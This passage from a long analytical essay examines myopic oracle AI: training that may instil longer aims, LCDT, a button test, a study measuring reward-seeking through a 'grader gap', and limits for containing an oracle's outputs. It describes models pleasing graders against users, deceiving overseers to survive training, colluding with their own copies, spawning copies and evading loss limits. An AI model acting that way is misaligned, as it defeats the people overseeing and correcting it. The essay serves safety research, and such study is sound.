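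An oracle can forecast accurately without trying to maximise its score. Suppose two forecasts would each come true if announced: an 80% chance of a merger, or a 30% chance. With a logarithmic score, the expected scores are about −0.50 and −0.61, so a score-maximiser announces 80%. An oracle that only reports its probability estimates doesn't favour either forecast. The post gives some reason to expect this honest kind, because both kinds have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to do a further calculation that doesn't improve its score in training.

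The post calls myopia a plausible default, but considers complete blindness unlikely to arise by default, though ideal for safety. One commenter thought oracles would obviously be myopic and wondered why anyone discussed the alternatives at such length. The reply was that myopia was more likely than not, but that nothing in the training pushed towards it and nobody could yet test for it. This seems fair for training on historical data, where longer-term aims never affect the score. Training on live questions is a harder case, because a longer-term aim can then change what the system does.

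### Whether training removes longer aims

A forum user called Ofer, commenting on a 2019 post in which Dai described counterfactual oracles as a form of supervised learning, imagined a simple training method. It leaves a network unchanged if the network passes an episode and replaces all its internal numbers with random ones if it fails. Each decision depends only on the present episode, but a network survives only as long as it keeps passing, so the method favours any network that makes its own future episodes easier.

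For example, suppose ordinary networks pass 90% of episodes and so last ten episodes on average, while networks that arrange easy questions for themselves pass 99% and last a hundred. Even if the random draw produces ordinary networks ten times as often, the method will spend equal time running each kind in the long run.

Dai replied that gradient descent shouldn't do this, because it lowers the error on the present episode and so moves away from settings that do worse now in order to do better later. Ofer agreed that he had misunderstood this and withdrew his argument about gradient descent. He still thought the argument applied to evolutionary algorithms, which copy the more successful networks with small changes and discard the others.

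Christiano added that he wouldn't call Ofer's method episodic, since it optimises total performance. He said that most commonly used training algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward within each episode. Dai hadn't known this and so had misread him. But Christiano's claim is about what the training method optimises, and a network can do well by that standard while pursuing a different goal.

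Hubinger thought it quite plausible that training would produce a farsighted network, because such networks might be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai at first took this to mean that gradient descent could settle on a farsighted network. He then doubted it, because such a network would presumably have some internal numbers that set how far ahead it looks, and gradient descent could keep reducing them until the network was fully myopic.

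Hubinger answered with reinforcement learning over many steps, where training rewards a system for giving weight to later steps until the episode ends. If the system's actions in the real world also affect the next episode, the natural way to generalise may be to give weight to steps beyond the current episode too. Dai said he had been thinking of a supervised oracle that gives one answer per episode. He suggested also training systems not to give weight to later steps within an episode, but then added that a trained system could acquire the wrong aim in so many ways that researchers should probably work on the general problem instead of blocking this one.

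Dai's argument seems right when pursuing a longer-term aim lowers the present score. Training would strongly correct an oracle that gave up a tenth of its accuracy to influence next year's questions. But when an oracle can pursue such aims with almost no loss of score, the gradient is close to zero, so training would hardly correct it.

Developers can also reward long-term goals unintentionally. Hubinger's example was population-based training, in which developers train many networks side by side and repeatedly replace the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. A company does something similar on a small scale if it trains ten oracles myopically and then keeps the one its customers return to most often.

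Some developers deliberately reward a model for improving its later attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a method called LaMer, which gives a language model several attempts at the same task. Training credits each action with the later rewards in its own attempt, plus the rewards from subsequent attempts, which are multiplied by a discount factor once for each attempt that separates them from the action. With a factor of 0.5, an action that produces no reward in its own attempt but leads to a reward of 1 in the next gets a credit of 0.5. Between attempts, the model writes notes on what went wrong, and training rewards those notes according to how well the next attempt goes.

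Scoring early attempts partly on the results of later ones is a sensible way to teach exploration, but the model learns to write text for its effect on later performance. The whole series is one long episode, because an early attempt's score isn't final until the last attempt ends. An owner who wants a myopic oracle should therefore find out how the developers assigned credit before testing the finished system.

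### The button test

*Open Problems with Myopia* offers a simple test for a reward-seeking system. Pressing a button gives the system +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. The system presses the button if it gives weight only to the present episode, but not if it weights both equally.

The test measures a threshold. If *w* is the weight that the system puts on the next episode's reward, relative to the present one, it gains by pressing when

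1 − 10w > 0

or when *w* is less than 0.1. A system with a weight of 5% also presses, even though it isn't myopic. A penalty of 10,000 would catch any weight above 0.01%, but only in the next episode. A system that cares about its influence five years from now might ignore the next episode's reward entirely. And if it recognises the test and expects its developers to discard systems that refrain, it will press the button for the sake of its longer aims.

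Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because a myopic system may also refrain from pressing. If it reasons superrationally, it may expect its predecessor to have made the same choice, and each system gets 0 if they all refrain but 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press.

Another reason is that the system may not know which episode it is in. In a variation, pressing the button penalises every episode after the thousandth. A system that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past that point does better by refraining, even if it cares only about the present episode. Ofer described a more worrying version in a comment on Dai's post. An oracle might use its answer to start many copies of itself in conditions that guarantee a perfect score, because it would then probably be one of those copies. Christiano replied that training would penalise such behaviour if it appeared during training.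 That is little help if the opportunity arises only once the oracle is in use.

The test also assumes that the system wants reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes this for common kinds of reinforcement learning. A system rewarded for eating pizza might come to want pizza, and choose pizza over a reward that came without it. If a system wants something other than reward, its choice about the button is weak evidence of how far ahead it looks. *Open Problems with Myopia* mentions the extreme case of a system whose only current aim is to avoid pressing the button.

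One participant in the discussion thought it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce myopia by rewarding the right behaviour, at least without a better understanding of what kinds of systems training tends to find. He preferred to have an overseer examine how the system makes its decisions. The overseer would then need to know how to recognise myopic decision-making in the system's internal workings.

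### Assuming that other agents can't be influenced

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes one answer based on causal decision theory (CDT), which tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects. The agent can represent its situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Under LCDT (the L stands for "lonely"), the agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its own action to another agent's decision and replaces it with a fixed guess about what that agent will do. It treats its own future decisions the same way. It can still learn how people react to it, because it makes these cuts only when choosing an action.

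An LCDT system doesn't believe that its choices change what other agents do, so it has no incentive to deceive them. In one of the post's examples, a system goes through supervised steps and then unsupervised ones without knowing which it is in. Misbehaving in a supervised step earns 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving in an unsupervised step earns 4. An ordinary planner has reason to behave well some of the time so that it might reach the larger reward. The LCDT system doesn't expect the overseer to react to its choice, so it always misbehaves and the developers catch it in training. The rule is meant to make bad aims visible, but it doesn't correct them.

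LCDT severely limits what a system can do. An LCDT system can't ask somebody to open a door, because it believes that asking will make no difference. If a reviewer scores its answers, as in MONA, the system has no reason to prefer one answer to another. The post therefore recommends using such systems to imitate people, since a system can match its output to what a person would say without influencing that person.

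The rule also depends on the system recognising agents. If the system represents a reviewer as a collection of nerve cells, with no single part labelled as an agent, the rule doesn't stop it from manipulating her. The system can also still make long plans that don't involve anyone else. For example, it might start building a factory today because it already expects, for reasons unrelated to today's choice, to continue the work tomorrow.

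Joe Collman, a commenter, pointed out that the system could leave a person's decision alone and change its consequences, for example by swapping the wires behind two buttons. Adam Shimi replied that the system wouldn't try to hide this, so developers could notice it in training. Collman partly agreed, but expected that tricks people failed to notice would remain after they corrected the others.

In his best-known example, an LCDT system that considers burning someone's kite has to believe both that the kite will be gone and that its owner will probably go on flying it. Hubinger accepted this oddity because it arises only at the moment of decision. Collman had the practical worry that a system that believes it can't affect anyone may do people great harm for a tiny gain elsewhere, or delete itself to free some disk space. Hubinger answered that it would do so in training too, where developers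 could correct it. That answer is reasonable for deletion but poor for harm that takes three years to appear.

The problem is clearest when the answer builds a new agent. Suppose the fund asks an LCDT oracle for a trading program, and the oracle labels the learning agent from the earlier example as an agent. The oracle then chooses its answer as if nothing it writes in the code will change how that agent trades. It therefore has no incentive to make the agent collude with it or to make the agent honest, and it may rate every version as equally profitable. If the oracle doesn't label the learning agent as an agent, the cut doesn't apply, and the oracle will design the agent to earn as much profit as possible.

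Collman thought LCDT could produce a system that doesn't aim to create agents, but not one that doesn't create them, because an agent could still appear as a side effect of making some other part of the answer work better. He also argued that a system can't reliably avoid creating something if it is completely indifferent to its influence on that thing. Hubinger had called an earlier form of this worry, about agents inside the system's own simulations, a real concern. It is at least as serious when the user asks for a program, because the user will run any agent the program contains.

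### What the grader gap measures

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a related property in trained language models. The paper defines a system as *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model being trained at OpenAI was asked for a random odd number, but the request came with a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

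A model may distrust a claim in a prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages that presented certain claims as true, and trained two copies of the same model on them. The first copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions. If the first uses them in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points towards the graders' preference.

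The contrast matters because a single copy might use comprehensions simply from exposure to so much text about them. The researchers also ran versions in which the grader disagreed with the user or with a fictional EU regulation.

Across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run of reinforcement learning without safety training, the grader gap tended to rise as training went on. The gap stayed near zero when the disagreement was between two other authorities. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

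To check the method, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. The average gap was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. The gap changed far less for a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that the training had had a weaker effect on that model. The researchers also trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

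This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that the model has aims beyond the present episode. An ideal myopic oracle would follow its grader every time and have a gap of 100 points, but so would a system that pleases the grader today to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish the two.

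Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why the two are so hard to tell apart. It describes three families of motives that can all produce the behaviour training favours most, so all three are compatible with good scores. A system may want to influence the deployed model's behaviour, or want something closely tied to that influence, such as reward. It may want some further result that this influence would bring. Or it may have a mix of other motives that together happen to produce the same behaviour.

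A variation on the contrastive method could test for longer-term aims more directly. Both copies would learn that graders give list comprehensions and ordinary loops the same mark. One copy would also learn that developers keep models that write comprehensions in service for longer, and the other that they keep models that write loops. Since the choice wouldn't affect the mark, both copies of a myopic system should write comprehensions equally often. If the system aims to stay in service, each copy should favor the style it learned would keep it there. The researchers would still need a control for models that repeat any style they have read about, and a small difference between the copies might only mean that the model didn't believe the documents.

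*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that any behavioural measure of this kind relies on giving the model false beliefs about its oversight, and that there may be better ways to do this. An easier option is to write the start of the model's reasoning, stating what the grader prefers, and let the model continue. This wouldn't work well if the model does the relevant reasoning without putting it into words, as a deceptive system might.

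## How far a short horizon limits what the answer does

Suppose an owner could look inside an oracle and confirm that it optimizes only the score of its present answer. The owner might hope that this settles three things:

- *No motive*: the oracle has no reason to build a lasting agent for its own later benefit.
- *No foresight*: its answers contain no far-sighted planning.
- *No large effects*: its answers change little in the world after their scores are final.

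Each claim is stronger than the one before it. BoMAI supports the no-motive claim because it gains nothing from events outside its sealed room. The laboratory's forecast paper is a counterexample to the no-foresight claim, since an accurate forecast of a scheming author includes the schemes. The trading program that ruins its owner after the test week is a counterexample to the claim about large effects.

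### No motive to build something that lasts

The claim that the oracle has no motive to influence events after scoring follows almost directly from the definition of answer-level myopia. An agent that starts gathering money next year can't raise a score that became final this year. The oracle may still build a lasting agent if that agent scores better in the short term. It submitted the learning agent to the fund because that agent earned more in the test week, and it would have done so even if the agent had been certain to stop working afterwards.

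The claim also depends on how the oracle reasons about other oracles like itself. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that superrational reasoning can cancel the benefits of myopia, especially when new questions arrive before earlier ones resolve. Suppose a company asks every day for a price 30 days ahead, so that 29 later answers appear while each forecast is still open. If every answer gives up 0.01 of its own score to steer events, and this adds 0.001 to the score of each forecast already open, each forecast gains 0.029 and loses 0.01. An oracle that expects later answers to follow the same policy as its own therefore scores higher by steering. The company then gets a long series of answers that influence events together, even though the oracle optimizes only its present score. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would not steer, because steering would lower its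 score by 0.01.

A stricter time limit is only a partial solution. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* considers forbidding a system to plan beyond a fixed period, but nobody knows how to choose a period long enough for the system to be useful and too short for it to deceive people. Even a well-chosen limit can fail when the system is unsure which episode it is in.

### Can a short-sighted system do far-sighted work?

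In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger looked for a simple class of systems that could do everything people might want from an advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive them. His best guess was a system that cares only about its next action. To do a job that needs foresight, such as running a company, it would imitate a far-sighted process that people strongly believe to be safe. His main example was HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way.

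Yudkowsky objected to this first step and compared the rest of the plan to mice discussing what they will do once somebody has put a bell on the cat. His test case was an AI that designs a system of molecular machines powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. The machines must have the intended effects over hours and days, so designing them is far-sighted work. In his view, it doesn't matter if the process inside the AI looks myopic, just as it doesn't matter that a transistor contains no model of the future.

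A commenter called TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law, under which an AI whose plans would succeed in bringing about specifically chosen, far-reaching effects must have reasoned about far-reaching effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading, and Turner later argued for it with an example. If either of two roads to a shop may be closed, a plan that is sure to get you there has to depend on which one is closed. If twenty obstacles may each arise or not, the plan has to work in about a million different situations, and it is very unlikely to do so unless something has taken those obstacles into account.

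Hubinger accepted the law, but said that it didn't affect his proposal. He distinguished what a system reasons about from what it is trying to achieve. His imitator would need to reason carefully about what the molecular machines would do to work out what HCH would write. It would then write that answer because it matched HCH's, not because of what the machines would do later.

An imitator might still want more computers so that it could imitate more accurately. Hubinger proposed defining its objective over its own action instead of the state of the world, so that acquiring computers would have no value to it. He admitted that this left some problems, including superrational cooperation and the creation of other agents, and offered LCDT as evidence that they could be solved. Collman agreed that LCDT removes the bad incentives, but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful. A simulation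 of HCH contains simulated people, and an LCDT system would assume that none of its changes to the simulation could affect how those people behave.

### What the conservation law establishes

The law refutes the no-foresight claim for any answer that reliably brings about a distant goal, but the foresight doesn't have to come from the AI. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that engineers could use a brute-force search to find the arrangement of 100 atoms, in a box a nanometre wide, that transfers torque most efficiently. They could find tiny logic gates the same way, then use them to copy an existing microprocessor design on a smaller scale. Each search considers only the part being designed, and the engineers do all the long-term planning. It is unclear how much this method could achieve, but it shows that the law applies to the people and machines together.

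To show that the system is dangerous, the argument also needs TekhneMakre's separate claim that, by default, correct reasoning about far-reaching effects is aimed at the wrong effects and comes from a dangerous reasoner. If that claim describes what training usually produces, it is a reason to doubt that the owner will get a myopic system at all. Richard Ngo raised this doubt when he asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't just acquire HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce a system with the wrong goal, and said that later steps of his plan were meant to prevent this. But if the owner already has a myopic system, as this argument grants, the claim assumes what it needs to prove, because it equates reasoning about distant effects with pursuing them.

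Carlsmith, a philosopher who discusses the exchange in his report *Scheming AIs*, makes a similar criticism. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate reward proposes each step, and the person rewards the steps they recognise as good. If they can recognise good steps reliably, the AI's best way to get its reward is to propose a plan that works. The plan is far-sighted and beyond the person's ability, even though the AI doesn't want the billion dollars.

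Like MONA, the example relies on a supervisor who can tell good steps from bad ones, and Carlsmith accepts that some tasks, perhaps including Yudkowsky's molecular machines, may be too hard to supervise. He adds that an AI that can persuade its supervisor to reward bad plans will likely produce plans that look good but don't work. Those plans can do a lot of harm, but they are very different from plans designed to help an AI take over. This seems right for a truly myopic system, unless a takeover would itself raise the present score, which is why Carlsmith also assumes that the AI can't seize control of its rewards.

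### Copying a far-sighted author

A commenter called dxu, arguing as he thought Yudkowsky would, objected that a weak imitation of a far-sighted process leaves out the planning that made the process useful, while a good one includes that planning along with any deception the original would have practised, and so is no safer. He doubted that a simple filter could keep the useful planning and remove the deception, because both come from the same kind of reasoning about consequences.

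Hubinger replied that his proposal needed no filter, because people should choose a process that wouldn't deceive them. Nobody can run HCH directly, since it would need far too many people, so an AI that predicted its answers would still be useful. This answers the dilemma as long as such a process exists and is capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was probably too weak for a task like designing the molecular machines. He suggested strengthening it by having the system search for the best hypothesis, judged by both how plausible HCH finds it initially and how well it fits the evidence. He thought this would be safe for a myopic system to optimize, but he didn't show that it would be powerful enough.

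Edouard Harris restated the proposal using a trusted, clever person called Bob. If people could run Bob's mind a million times faster, he could do a million years of thinking in one year. Since they can't, they train an AI to imitate him and run the imitation faster. Harris thought the main difficulty would be finding a Bob whom everyone trusted enough. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about the imitation, because he expected the imitated Bobs to be imperfect and to kill everyone if people used them for vast amounts of work.

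The amount of work matters because even rare errors become likely over enough answers, and later answers may build on them. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls any imperfect imitation unsafe, which seems too strong, since many errors are trivial. Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky about systems that merely behave like Bob in training, but his proposal assumed a system that was really trying to imitate Bob, so that its errors would be honest mistakes. These are easier to find by testing, but they can still ruin a project.

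A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* objected that a myopic imitation of a far-sighted agent was close to a contradiction, because the far-sightedness is what makes the agent worth imitating. The commenter had in mind an oracle that would predict how a plan described by its user would turn out. Such an oracle has to reason about distant effects but doesn't need to imitate an author who wants them.

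This avoids the dilemma about imitation, but the user still has to find a good plan. The user could write a few plans and compare their forecasts. People would then still do the planning, but only with ideas that people can have. To do better, the user could have a machine generate a million plans and pick the one with the best forecast. The user and the machines together would then be searching for distant effects, and the winning plan might work for reasons nobody understood. Like a specification, the forecast would also have to cover everything the user cares about.

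### Picking the best of a thousand

If an answer has no hidden motive behind it, its later effects depend on which other properties come with a high score. A simple model can illustrate this, though its numbers aren't estimates for any real system.

Suppose an oracle considers 1,000 candidate answers and releases the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a score *X* and a later effect *Y*, which is positive if the answer helps people and negative if it harms them. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate, and they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. The later effect can then be written as

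Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

where *Z* is a standard normal variable that is independent of the score. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer's expected later effect therefore shifts by 3.24*r*.

Now call an answer harmful if its later effect is at least two standard deviations below average. About 2.3% of all candidates are harmful, and the share among chosen answers depends on *r*:

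| Correlation between score and later effect | Average shift in later effect | Chance that the chosen answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.97 | About 14% |
| −0.1 | −0.32 | About 4.6% |
| 0 | 0 | About 2.3% |
| 0.1 | +0.32 | About 1% |
| 0.3 | +0.97 | About 0.1% |

A hostile system that chose the most harmful candidate would shift the later effect by the full −3.24. Myopia prevents that, which is a large benefit. But at *r* = 0, the owner gets the later effects of a randomly chosen candidate, so harmful answers are as common as they are among the candidates. If the owner carries out a hundred answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 90%.

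The correlation depends on the question and the scoring. It is negative for trading programs like the one that sold crash insurance. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a reason to expect a positive correlation for some forecasts that come true once people have read them. If a forecast shows readers that an action will hurt them, they probably won't take it, so the forecasts that still come true tend to describe outcomes the readers can accept. The post mentions exceptions in which readers don't see that their action causes the harm, or each has good reason to act anyway, as when everyone sells shares because the oracle has predicted a fall.

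Owners can also try to raise the correlation by scoring answers for their likely later effects. Carlsmith points out that developers already want ordinary AI systems to take such effects into account. For example, they want a system to refuse to help a user build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. As with MONA, whoever scores a myopic system's answers has to account for the later effects.

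Myopia also makes testing more informative. As the commenter leogao put it, a system that isn't trying to deceive people would have to get very lucky for its bad behaviour to escape notice. If 2.3% of its answers are harmful and a test reveals the harm, testing a hundred answers will probably turn up two or three. Hubinger relies on this in his plan to look for faults by trying the system on many examples and then retraining it. He claims only that good behaviour in those tests will carry over to similar situations, and the third year of a program's use may not be similar enough.

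The model probably understates how bad rare disasters can be. In a normal distribution, hardly any candidate is more than five standard deviations from the average, but a program that copies itself onto other computers could do thousands of times more damage than a typical bad program. The correlation could also change among the highest-scoring answers. Simple trading rules that earn more in a week may really be better, while the highest profits may come from programs that take enormous risks. An owner who measured *r* on ordinary programs would then misjudge the one the oracle chose.

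### What a real bound would have to restrict

A guarantee about later effects therefore has to cover both the answer and what people let it do. It would need limits on the answer's information, running time and permissions, and on which people or machines may act on it.

A short answer limits how much information an oracle can put into it, but if the answer is a program, it can take in more after its release. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* applies limits from control theory derived by Touchette and Lloyd. Roughly, each bit a controller learns about a system lets it reduce uncertainty about the system's state by at most one more bit than it could without observing the system. A one-kilobyte trading program contains 8,000 bits. If it reads 8,000 bits of market data every second, within an hour it has received 3,600 times as much information as the oracle put into it. An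 owner who wants to limit the program's control over the market therefore has to restrict what it can read as well as its length.

Time limits and permissions work only in combination. Suppose a broker's system stops the program from losing more than 1,000 a day and closes its account after seven days. The fund could still lose more than 7,000, because the program could sell three-month insurance on its last day or start a copy of itself under another account. To keep the loss within 7,000, the owner also has to forbid the program from making contracts that outlast the run, starting new programs or changing the limits. If the software that enforces these rules works, the bound holds whatever the oracle's goals were. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists limits on sensors and actuators among the ways to box a superintelligent AI. Here the owner would apply the same kind of limits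 to the program the oracle wrote.

A plan or a persuasive message acts through its readers, so it has no running time of its own. Deleting the file after a week doesn't change the mind of a reader who already believes it. The owner can restrict who reads the message, how they may act on it and whether they may pass it on, but these limits are much harder to enforce on people than on software. Even the one-bit answer about the dam's floodgates needs such rules, since an engineer who must get a colleague's agreement can do less harm with a wrong answer than a machine that opens the gates at once.

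The limit on who may act on the oracle's answers has to apply to other AI systems too. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term one, for instance by having a machine carry out every answer. He adds that the two systems still have different alignment problems, since the wrong instructions can make many useful things dangerous. The difference matters for deciding who is responsible. It also matters for prevention, because an owner who controls access to the oracle can forbid such a machine.

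These limits would apply equally to an oracle with long-term aims, but such an oracle would have a reason to look for gaps in them. A myopic oracle has a reason to look only for gaps that raise its present score. That reason can still be strong if the score comes from a test run under the same limits, because a program that evades a loss limit may earn more during the test.

The delivery company could use limits of this kind and keep its route planner. It could let the program suggest routes but not send orders or buy anything. It could also make the program's licence expire every week unless the program passed a new test on recent deliveries, which would mean about 417 tests over eight years. The company would then have at most a week of damage from any fault that showed up in the test. Other faults could continue for years, but they could harm the company only through routes that its drivers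 agreed to follow.
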